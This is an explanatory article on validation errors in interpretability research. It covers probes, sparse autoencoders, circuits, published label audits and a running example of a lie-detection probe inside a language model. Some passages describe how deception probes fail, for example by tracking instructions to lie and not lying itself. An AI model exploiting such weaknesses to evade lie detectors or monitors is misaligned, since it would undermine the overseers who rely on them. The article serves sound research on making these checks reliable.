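# Common validation pitfalls in interpretability research: confirmation bias, cherry-picking, p-hacking, overfitting and confounds

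## What an interpretability finding claims, and how it can mislead

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Developers design a training process that adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs, rather than writing its abilities by hand. The finished network can work well even though its developers have little idea how. A good explanation would help people monitor AI systems and predict what they will do in new situations. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe how far the field still is from such explanations. They criticize researchers for commonly treating hypotheses about a network as conclusions.

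Confirmation bias, cherry-picking, p-hacking, overfitting and confounds cause many of the misleading findings in interpretability research. These errors also occur outside AI, but they take particular forms with interpretability tools, so the tools need explaining first.

### The main methods

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The text passes through a stack of layers, each a stage of computation. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them, called activations. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is one number. Early researchers studied neurons one at a time, hoping to find, for example, one that responds to dogs. Many neurons seemed to respond to several kinds of thing, so later researchers have often studied directions, which are fixed combinations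 of many neurons.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. For example, a sentiment probe trained on the activations for a thousand film reviews learns a weighted sum of those activations that is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without specifying a property to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and one latent might be active wherever a text mentions Paris. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards only accurate rewriting with few directions. It doesn't reward latents that a person can understand. After training, a person or another model looks over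 the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a label. Researchers then measure how well the label predicts where the latent is active, and this is the automated interpretability score. A label can also score well if it describes something that merely accompanies the latent's real trigger.

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affects the output. In a photograph that a model classifies as a dog, the map might highlight the pixels around the ears.

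The remaining methods interfere with the model. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the prompts are "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If an activation from the Italian prompt changes the answer to the French one from Paris to Rome, that activation matters for the difference between the two. The experiment can't show which activations matter for what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. If the model can then no longer name the capital, the answer depended on that component.

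A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph of the model's internal features showed a "Texas" feature becoming active on the way to the answer "Austin". On its own, the graph was a hypothesis, especially since the experimenters had built it on a more readable stand-in for the model. They then suppressed the Texas feature in the real model and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

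### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a researcher reports finding "refusal" in layer 20 of a language model, where refusal means declining requests such as help with a burglary. The report can mean at least four things. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to show how much the evidence required for each meaning differs.

A finding about layer 20 may mean only that its activations contain information about whether the model will refuse. Someone who saw only those activations could then predict refusal better than chance, so p(refusal | activation) ≠ p(refusal). A successful probe shows this much, but not whether the model uses the information. For example, an earlier layer might detect the mention of a crime, and that signal might affect layer 20 and the refusal by separate routes.

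To claim that the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activation and measure p(refusal | do(activation := new value)), where "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than just observing it. If the refusal rate differs from the rate without the change, the activation influences refusal, at least on the prompts tested.

Saying that a component carries out a particular step, for example that it is *the* refusal mechanism, is a stronger claim still. Patching can show that changing a component is enough to shift the behaviour, but the behaviour may not depend on that component if another pathway can also produce it. A different circuit may also explain the results equally well, in which case the evidence cannot single out one explanation (the problem of identifiability). *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes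 two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because of how the experimenters had worked. A high score on a standard test does not rule out other explanations. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), researchers often cite such scores in support of causal claims without stating the assumptions needed to get from the score to the claim.

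The fourth claim is that the finding holds for other inputs or other models. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit matched a model's average behaviour on a task well but its behaviour on individual prompts poorly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a direct test of this claim for lie detection. The experimenters train a probe on replies from models instructed to deceive, then score it on three other kinds of lying, including a game in which the model claims the opposite of its established self-description.

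Not every purpose needs the strongest claim. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school, which judges a method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks and sets aside whether it finds true mechanisms. Somebody who wants an alarm for dishonest replies may be content with information that is present in the model, even if the model doesn't use it. Joshi and colleagues respond that the alarm will be used on inputs unlike those in the tests, and that success on the tests is evidence about those inputs only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the tests and fail later. This seems right, and it means that a pragmatist who makes no claim about mechanism still depends on a claim about other inputs.

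In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with what the method could establish. The wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence did in 53.5% of cases, or 47% after they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrasing. One claim in eight was two levels too strong, typically a probing result worded as the model "encodes" something. These numbers are rough because language models did the annotation, with moderate agreement among them, and the sample was not a formal cross-section of the field. Joshi and colleagues also warn against reading the figure as a measure of untrustworthy findings, since many authors write "encodes" when they mean "a probe can decode".

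### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning the model did not use.

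Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was arbitrary.

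Automatic checks can also miss a wrong explanation. Šekrst and Geld examine natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes an activation in a few English phrases and another turns those phrases back into an activation. The explanation passes if the second activation is close to the first. But an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does in the model, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing them.

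No test measures faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls its evaluation an open problem because researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and need not agree. In work on circuits, for example, "faithfulness" usually refers to one such proxy, how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's output. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful everywhere, since explanations simplify. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

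### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Exploratory work looks for hypotheses and confirmatory work tests them. A researcher who scrolls through an SAE's latents and notices one that is active on insults is exploring. To test that observation, the researcher writes down what the latent should do on a fresh set of texts, and what would count as failure, before running the model on them. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends labelling each part of a study as exploratory or confirmatory, so that readers know which kind of result they are reading.

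Most discoveries about networks begin with exploration, and interpretability needs a great deal of it because networks are still poorly understood. But a paper can mislead readers if it presents the result of a search as the result of a test. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that this is usual in machine learning, where most empirical work is exploratory but readers take it as confirmatory. The same confusion can arise in circuit research. Sharkey and colleagues describe how researchers guess at a component's function, test the guess, and revise it repeatedly until they are satisfied. The paper normally presents only the final description, so readers cannot see how many guesses came before it.

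### A running example: the lying detector

Suppose a team announces a "lying detector" inside a language model. The team asked the model factual questions, told it to answer some honestly and lie on others, and recorded its activations. They then trained a probe on these activations to separate lies from honest answers. They also found an SAE latent, which they labeled "deception", and published ten passages on which it is active.

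*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported probes that distinguished deceptive from non-deceptive arguments with more than 90% accuracy in the best cases, but only at chance level in the smallest models. It also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that "encode deception", depending on the model. An accurate probe is therefore poor evidence that a model has a single direction for lying.

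In the imaginary case the model contains no lying detector at all. Each of the five errors could still have led to the announcement.

Confirmation bias could have produced the label. The team hoped to find deception and stopped looking once it saw spies and swindlers in the passages. The passages also contain a lot of quoted speech, and nobody checked whether the latent is active on honest dialogue or inactive on plain lies.

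The printed examples could be cherry-picked. If the latent is active on three hundred passages and ten of them happen to concern lying, printing only those ten would make it look as if the latent represents lying.

For p-hacking, suppose the team tried 60 layers, three token positions and two ways of cleaning the data, which makes 360 analyses, and reported the best. On 100 test replies with no signal whatever, a single analysis will score about 50%, give or take five points. The best of 360 independent ones will score about 65%. (Real analyses overlap, so luck would carry the team somewhat less far.)

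A linear probe can easily overfit a small dataset. If each activation consists of 4,000 numbers and the team has 200 replies, a probe can almost always separate the replies labeled "lie" from those labeled "honest" perfectly, even if the team assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A perfect score on the replies used to train the probe is therefore no evidence that it detects lying.

The design has a confound because every lie came with an instruction to lie. The probe may respond to that instruction, or to some trace of it in the reply. Real lie detectors have this weakness too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it, such as obeying instructions, and every earlier probe they examined failed at least one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the reasoning for a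 related case: if the true answer and the answer the task prescribes coincide on every training example, the data cannot show which the probe tracks.

### Telling the errors apart

Cherry-picking selects what readers see, while p-hacking selects what the researchers analyse. A team that runs one analysis and prints only its ten best passages has cherry-picked, whereas a team that runs 360 analyses and reports every passage from the best one has p-hacked. *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* makes a similar distinction, treating unreported outcomes as cherry-picking and practices such as dropping outliers after checking the effect on the result as p-hacking. Both are related to HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. *Big little lies* explains that a p-hacker keeps the hypothesis and adjusts the analysis to support it, whereas in HARKing the hypothesis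 itself may change to fit the data.

Overfitting and confounds show up in different data. An overfitted probe fails on new replies of the same kind as those it was trained on. A confounded probe can keep passing that test, because the lies in those replies still come with instructions to lie. It fails only when lying and the instruction to lie occur separately, for instance when a model lies without being told to or tells the truth despite being told to lie.

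Lan and colleagues pair pitfalls with checks, much as the table below does, and caution that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

| Error | Definition | Question left unanswered | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Researchers seek and accept evidence for the mechanism they expect, and neglect rival explanations | Would another explanation fit the same observations equally well? | Name the rivals beforehand and run an experiment on which their predictions differ |
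| Cherry-picking | Researchers show the examples or tasks that fit and leave out the rest | What does a typical case look like? | Show random samples and report the failures |
| p-hacking | Researchers try many analyses and report the successful ones as if they had planned them | How often would that many attempts succeed by chance? | Fix the analysis in advance, or report every attempt and correct for their number |
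| Overfitting | An explanation or probe matches accidents of the data behind it | Does it work on new data of the same kind? | Test on held-out data, which played no part in building or choosing the explanation |
| Confound | Another property varies together with the one under study, so that either could cause the result | Which of the two properties is responsible? | Test on data, or with interventions, that separate the two |

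## Confirmation bias: seeing the expected mechanism

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and accept evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023), data scientists who have spent a long time building a model have beliefs about how it works, and more readily accept explanations that agree with them.

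Having such beliefs is not the error. Suppose a researcher compares an expected explanation H with a rival R in the light of some evidence E. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)].

The first ratio on the right is the researcher's opinion before seeing the evidence, so expectations belong there. The second is how much better H predicts the evidence than R does, and expectations should not affect it. A biased researcher checks that E is likely if H is true, but not how likely it would be if R were true. If the imaginary "deception" latent from the lying-detector example represents deception, the chance of finding spies and swindlers in its top passages might be 90%. If it represents quoted speech, the chance might still be 60%, since stories about spies contain a lot of dialogue. The passages would then favour deception by only 1.5 to 1.

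Expectations affect which hypotheses a researcher tests. Someone who has read about a mechanism in one model tends to look for it in the next and to choose tools suited to finding it. For example, a probe trained to detect deception can only classify an input as deceptive or not, so its output can't identify quoted speech.

Expectations also affect labels. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving more weight to some than to others. Suppose a head often favours the token just before the current one, but often favours others too. A researcher who needs a "previous-token head" to complete a circuit is likely to call it one, while someone with no circuit in mind might call its role unclear.

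When a prediction fails, the researcher can drop the hypothesis or explain the failure away. If ablating an attention head changes nothing, for example, another component may have compensated for it. This does happen in networks, so the explanation may be correct, but looking for such explanations only when the result is unwelcome is biased. Researchers also recheck their code after a surprising result but stop checking and write up a pleasing one, so bugs that favour the hypothesis survive longer.

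### From "it makes sense" to "it is right"

Interpretability researchers often reason informally that an explanation is probably right because it makes sense to an expert. The full inference needs four premises.

1. An expert finds the explanation sensible.
2. Experts find correct explanations sensible much more often than incorrect ones.
3. Correct explanations are not too rare among the candidates.
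4. Nobody selected this explanation for sounding sensible.

We have little reason to assume that experts can tell correct explanations from incorrect ones by how sensible they sound. Training rewards a network for its outputs, whether or not a person would have thought of its method. Experts could learn to judge explanations if they regularly found out which ones were right, but in interpretability they seldom do. Some saliency maps look convincing even after researchers randomise the network's weights.

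Expert approval is also weaker evidence when correct explanations are rare. Suppose that one candidate in five is correct, and that experts approve of 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. An approved explanation then has a 31% chance of being correct. If experts approved of only 10% of the incorrect ones, the chance would be 69%, so inferring correctness from approval can work where experts have a good record.

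Selection often makes the last premise false. If a researcher revises an explanation until it sounds right, the final version will sound right whether or not it is correct, and approval from a colleague with the same background then adds little evidence.

### How people read explanations

Kaur and colleagues (2024) report that, in several studies, both machine-learning practitioners and lay users misused interpretability tools and trusted them too much. In one experiment, eleven data scientists at a large technology company used one of two popular explanation tools to examine a model that predicts income. The experimenters built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the ages of some high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the eleven noticed. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."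 On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The experimenters then surveyed 197 people and gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important factors appeared most important. These people were as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, but less confident that the model was. They seem to have noticed that something was odd and blamed the model. This shows excessive trust in a tool more than confirmation bias, since the rearranged charts presumably contradicted what people expected about income.

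Faithful explanations can mislead too. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models. The explanations were of four types: the model's structure, a plot of its decisions, a ranking of the factors by importance, and a counterfactual (the smallest change that would alter the decision). Participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and another that it left open. For example, a counterfactual might tell a loan applicant that a slightly higher income would have led to approval, but not how important income is to the model. Participants understood the importance rankings and decision plots best, but also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Those who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

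The two experiments suggest that a reader's feeling of having understood an explanation is a poor safeguard against confirmation bias. They don't measure that bias among interpretability researchers, because neither compared people with different prior beliefs about the model and the participants were not specialists in network internals.

### AI agents and published labels

Researchers have begun to give some of this work to language models. The models' training data includes interpretability papers, which can bias them toward the mechanisms those papers describe. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They gave it circuits that other researchers had located and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could request attention patterns, run activation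 patching, and see which words a component's output promotes. In each round it had to state several hypotheses and design experiments to test them, with new prompts where useful. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

The experimenters tested the agent on six published circuit analyses, each with 8 to 64 attention heads. Another model, GPT-5, tried to pair each of the agent's descriptions with the right one from the original paper. By this measure the agent looked competitive with human experts, although it rarely matched them completely. A simpler system that read a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well.

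This way of scoring assumes that the published descriptions are correct. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. This is far more often than chance would predict with dozens of earlier tokens to choose from, so the label describes a real tendency, but it fails in most cases. The label came from work on a single task and may fit better there.

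Another published label covered forty attention heads in LLaMA-7B. The prompts listed which object was in which box and then asked about one box, and the original paper described these heads as fetching the right object. Over 500 examples, one of the heads attended most to the right object 90% of the time, and another did so 2% of the time. An agent that accurately described the second head would have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts' label.

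The agent's successes were also hard to interpret. One of the six tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed heads by layer and number and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. Claude's knowledge had not been apparent in the agent's ordinary work, where it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. On the task with the boxes, Claude said it did not know the published circuit but guessed a broadly similar mechanism.

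To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

They ran the sentence-completion task with α at 0 and at steps from 0.5 to 1, three times at each value. Accuracy barely changed up to 0.7 and fell sharply above that. An agent relying on memory alone should have done equally well at every level, so the agent was relying at least partly on the evidence.

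The flat part could mean that the agent filled the gaps from memory, or that it could still see the pattern through the noise. If a head gives 87% of its attention to the right name, then at α = 0.7 the name keeps about 26%, while the shuffled copy puts about 61% on an arbitrary token. Because that token changes from prompt to prompt and the name's role does not, comparing ten prompts can still reveal the pattern. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but another could, by giving the agent clean results from one head labeled with another head's number. If the agent relied on memory, it would describe the head with that number, and if it relied on evidence, it would describe the head that produced the results.

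### Two accounts of group multiplication

Experts can also disagree about a tiny network whose task is fully understood, as in two contradictory studies that Lan and colleagues describe. Both teams trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements of five objects, a and b, and output their product ab, which is the result of doing one rearrangement after the other. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the product of any two is also one of the 120. Mathematicians call this set, with this form of multiplication, a group.

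Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Each rearrangement g can be assigned a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). This assignment is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. The score is highest when c = ab. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and almost all of its input and output weights. Chughtai and colleagues could also extract ρ(ab) from the neurons, and removing the parts the account relies on destroyed performance.

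Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. They concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5. A neuron for this coset receives one number from a and another from b, and the two cancel exactly when ab is in the coset. If the neuron is active, then object 1 does not end up in position 5. Twenty-five kinds of neuron, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify the answer.

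Nearly all the neurons in Stander and colleagues' 228 networks, trained on permutations of five or six objects, took roughly constant values on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected from the cancellation. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For example, the output scores would follow the same formula if the network were counting the cosets that ab and c share. When they looked for matrix multiplication in the neurons, they found only a trivial case in which the matrix is a single number.

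Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that in every network they examined, each neuron both used a single irreducible representation and was constant on cosets. The two teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step unexplained, and Stander and colleagues had left the output weights largely unexplained. In the combined account, the neurons' weights come from a small set of vectors that the representation permutes, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, since the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

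Wu and colleagues tested each account by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, measured how far the real network could depart from it, and counted the inputs on which the departure was too small to change the answer. Across 100 networks trained on five objects, the combined account guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half and nothing for most of the others. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. Wu and colleagues note that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may set the minimum lower than necessary. More damagingly, Stander and colleagues' interventions gave results in the same direction when repeated on a network where the coset account cannot hold. In terms of Bayes' rule, P(E | R) was also high, so passing those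 tests only weakly supported the coset account.

Most of the published evidence fitted both accounts, and the two properties are mathematically related, so careful researchers with no expectations could have disagreed. But expectations probably influenced which account each team reached. Chughtai and colleagues were generalising an algorithm that Nanda and others had found in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and they describe their lines of evidence as "mostly mirroring" that earlier study. They extracted ρ(ab) from the neurons, which shows that the information is there but does not show whether the network got it by multiplying matrices.

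The papers do not prove confirmation bias, since they don't record which alternatives each team considered and dropped. Stander and colleagues first noticed the same concentration on irreducible representations but changed their interpretation after looking further, which is the opposite of what confirmation bias would produce. The better-supported explanation of the conflict is that the evidence fit more than one interpretation, though expectation is a likely reason each team stopped where it did.

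Later work has kept parts of both accounts. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related network with a different activation function, trained on every pair of inputs. They proved that each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where the two differ). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extended cosets, in an approximate form, to modular addition.

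### Checks

The most direct protection is to write down rival hypotheses with different predictions before running the experiment. Preregistration does this publicly. In one run, for example, the agent examined head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small, which promotes "Mary" in the sentence about the drink. It proposed several hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, whoever is not acting, or the first person mentioned if that person is not acting. It then tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". Nobody gives anything here, and the person who isn't acting comes second, so strong attention to Michael would favour the second hypothesis over the other two.

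Although the agent stated rival hypotheses, its final description of the head still claimed that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested. The agent also scored no better than the one-pass system, but the score was based only on final answers, so it couldn't capture improvements in the process.

In blind labelling, the person who names a pattern doesn't know what the team hopes to find. For the lying detector, a colleague would receive the top passages of the "deception" latent mixed in with those of, say, nineteen other latents, and would label all twenty sets. If the colleague labels only the right set "deception", the label has some support. If five sets get that label, the colleague is finding deception in ordinary text. Several people should label the sets independently, because one person may choose the matching word by luck. Labellers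 who share a background also share expectations, though, so all of them may prefer a human theme such as deceit to a dull one such as quotation marks. Blind auditing games apply the same principle to whole investigations.

A team can also assign a colleague to refute the explanation, with time to run experiments and credit for succeeding. Stander and colleagues did something close to this from outside the original team. They thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence. The refuter should choose inputs that are likely to break the description. For the "deception" latent, these would include the honest dialogue and plain lies that nobody had tried. The 150 ordinary passages served this purpose for head 2.6. It also helps to run the planned test on a network where the hypothesis is known to be false, as Wu and colleagues did.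 If that network passes, the test can't support the hypothesis.

### Expectations in exploration

One objection is that nobody can explore a network without expectations, because even a small network has too many weights and activations to look at without some idea of what might matter. Lan and colleagues want stricter auditing, but they accept that a new field benefits from a free-form start while good practice is still unclear. The group-multiplication work supports their point. Only someone who knew group theory would have recognised cosets in a histogram of activations. Once Stander and colleagues had the idea, they could check each neuron against all 156 subgroups of the five-object group by computer. The expectation Chughtai and colleagues brought from modular addition also led them to a real property of the neurons.

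The objection is right about where hypotheses come from, but that doesn't justify letting the same expectation decide how to read the results. A researcher can follow a hunch for weeks and still write down, before the deciding experiment, what would count against it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* began with the hypothesis that networks would use the Chinese Remainder Theorem and ended with an approximate version of the theorem.

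Listing rival explanations has a limit, because people can list only the ones they think of. Neither team in the dispute had proposed the combined account. Wu and colleagues discovered that even this account was incomplete when they tried to guarantee the accuracy of their networks and failed for about half. When they inspected those networks, they found that many departed from the explanation in ways they had not anticipated.

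## Cherry-picking: showing the examples that fit

Cherry-picking means showing the examples that support a claim and leaving out the others, so readers can't tell how typical those examples are. Blind labelling protects against a colleague's expectations, but it doesn't help if somebody has already cherry-picked the passages.

Researchers can choose what to show at three levels. They choose the inputs that illustrate a component, such as the ten passages printed for the imaginary "deception" latent. They choose which components to present, perhaps five latents out of thousands, and which behaviours or prompts become case studies. A fair choice at one level doesn't make up for an unfair one at another. If a paper prints random passages for each of five hand-picked latents, readers still learn nothing about the latents it left out.

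Cherry-picking does not require bad intent. Tools for browsing neurons and latents commonly sort inputs by activation and display the highest-activating ones, so the tool has selected the examples before the researcher sees any.

### Labels from the strongest activations

Researchers usually label a latent from the ten or twenty tokens that activate it most in a large collection of text, and the surrounding words. An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to inspect, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models write the descriptions and help score them.

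The strongest activations are a sensible place to look for a hypothesis, but a poor place to test one. Suppose a latent is active on 10,000 tokens of a text collection, and its top 20 all concern chess. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 concern chess, however, and the collection contains 5,000 chess tokens altogether. Then

precision = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%,

recall = 1,000 / 5,000 = 20%.

Precision is the share of the latent's activity that fits the label. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the topic on which the latent is active. A chess detector built on this latent would be wrong nine out of ten times it fired and would miss four fifths of the chess, even though the top 20 examples are all about chess. Of 20 tokens drawn at random from the 10,000 active ones, only about two would be about chess.

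A longer list of active tokens would reveal the low precision but not the low recall. The latent doesn't activate on the 4,000 missing chess tokens, so they can't appear in the list.

Feature absorption is one cause of low recall in SAEs. Training rewards an SAE for using few latents at a time. Suppose one latent is active on the names of cities and another on Paris. Both should be active on the word "Paris", but the SAE can save a latent by adding the "city" direction to the Paris latent and leaving the city latent silent. The city latent is then active on Lyon and Madrid but not on Paris, and a reader can't tell this from its top examples. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring recall before claiming that a latent represents a concept, and using interventions to test whether absorption explains the examples it misses.

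Descriptions can also score low when researchers test them on fresh tokens. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) arranged SAE units in a hierarchy and tested written rules for when each unit is active. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and silent tokens, so guessing scores 0.5. The rules for "child" units in the hierarchy scored 0.62 in a random sample and 0.54 in a sample matched for size.

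### One neuron, several meanings

A label can also depend on which text the researchers happened to use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied an early Google language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers fed it 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at which ones most activated single neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

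To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary combination of all the neurons), or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
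|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators agreed on far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they had not simply imagined the ones in the top ten. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. The patterns also changed with the text, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

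Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how the model arranges sentences. It places sentences with similar content close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar in content. In another collection, the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different region and share a different theme.

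Some directions kept a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into fifths, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily across the fifths. Chance would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. In each collection, 23% to 30% of pairs had one, but only 1.9% did in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, because the trend would have to appear four times. A researcher with one collection could not have distinguished these few pairs from the many whose trend did not hold across collections.

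The study covered one old model and one summary vector per sentence, so its percentages do not apply to current models. But researchers still use the method of looking at top examples, and any who use a single text collection run the same risk.

### Testing a description in both directions

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 descriptions drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6%.

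For each description, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. Huang and colleagues then checked whether the neuron became active on them. They also searched a large collection for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those phrases fit the description.

The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (recall, as in the chess example), and 50% of the phrases that activated them fit (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the description as a prediction about the neuron. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

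These descriptions had scored above 0.8 because the original test was too easy. It used ten passages, five in which the neuron was highly active and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the test reveals this only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If the share of passages containing it is p, the chance of that is

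1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If a number occurs in one passage in a thousand, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time. Near misses are the informative cases, because random text is full of things no one would confuse with the concept.

Vague wording makes descriptions harder to refute. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron is active on "pasta", a researcher can count that as a success, and if it isn't, they can say the description meant only pizza.

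Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. In one kind of test, they gave the model a sentence about a number, replaced the activations of certain neurons with those from a sentence about another number, and checked whether the answer changed to match the second sentence. On most tasks, neurons selected by their GPT-4 descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons selected by how closely their measured activity followed the concept had much more effect, so the model did have neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions did not identify them reliably.

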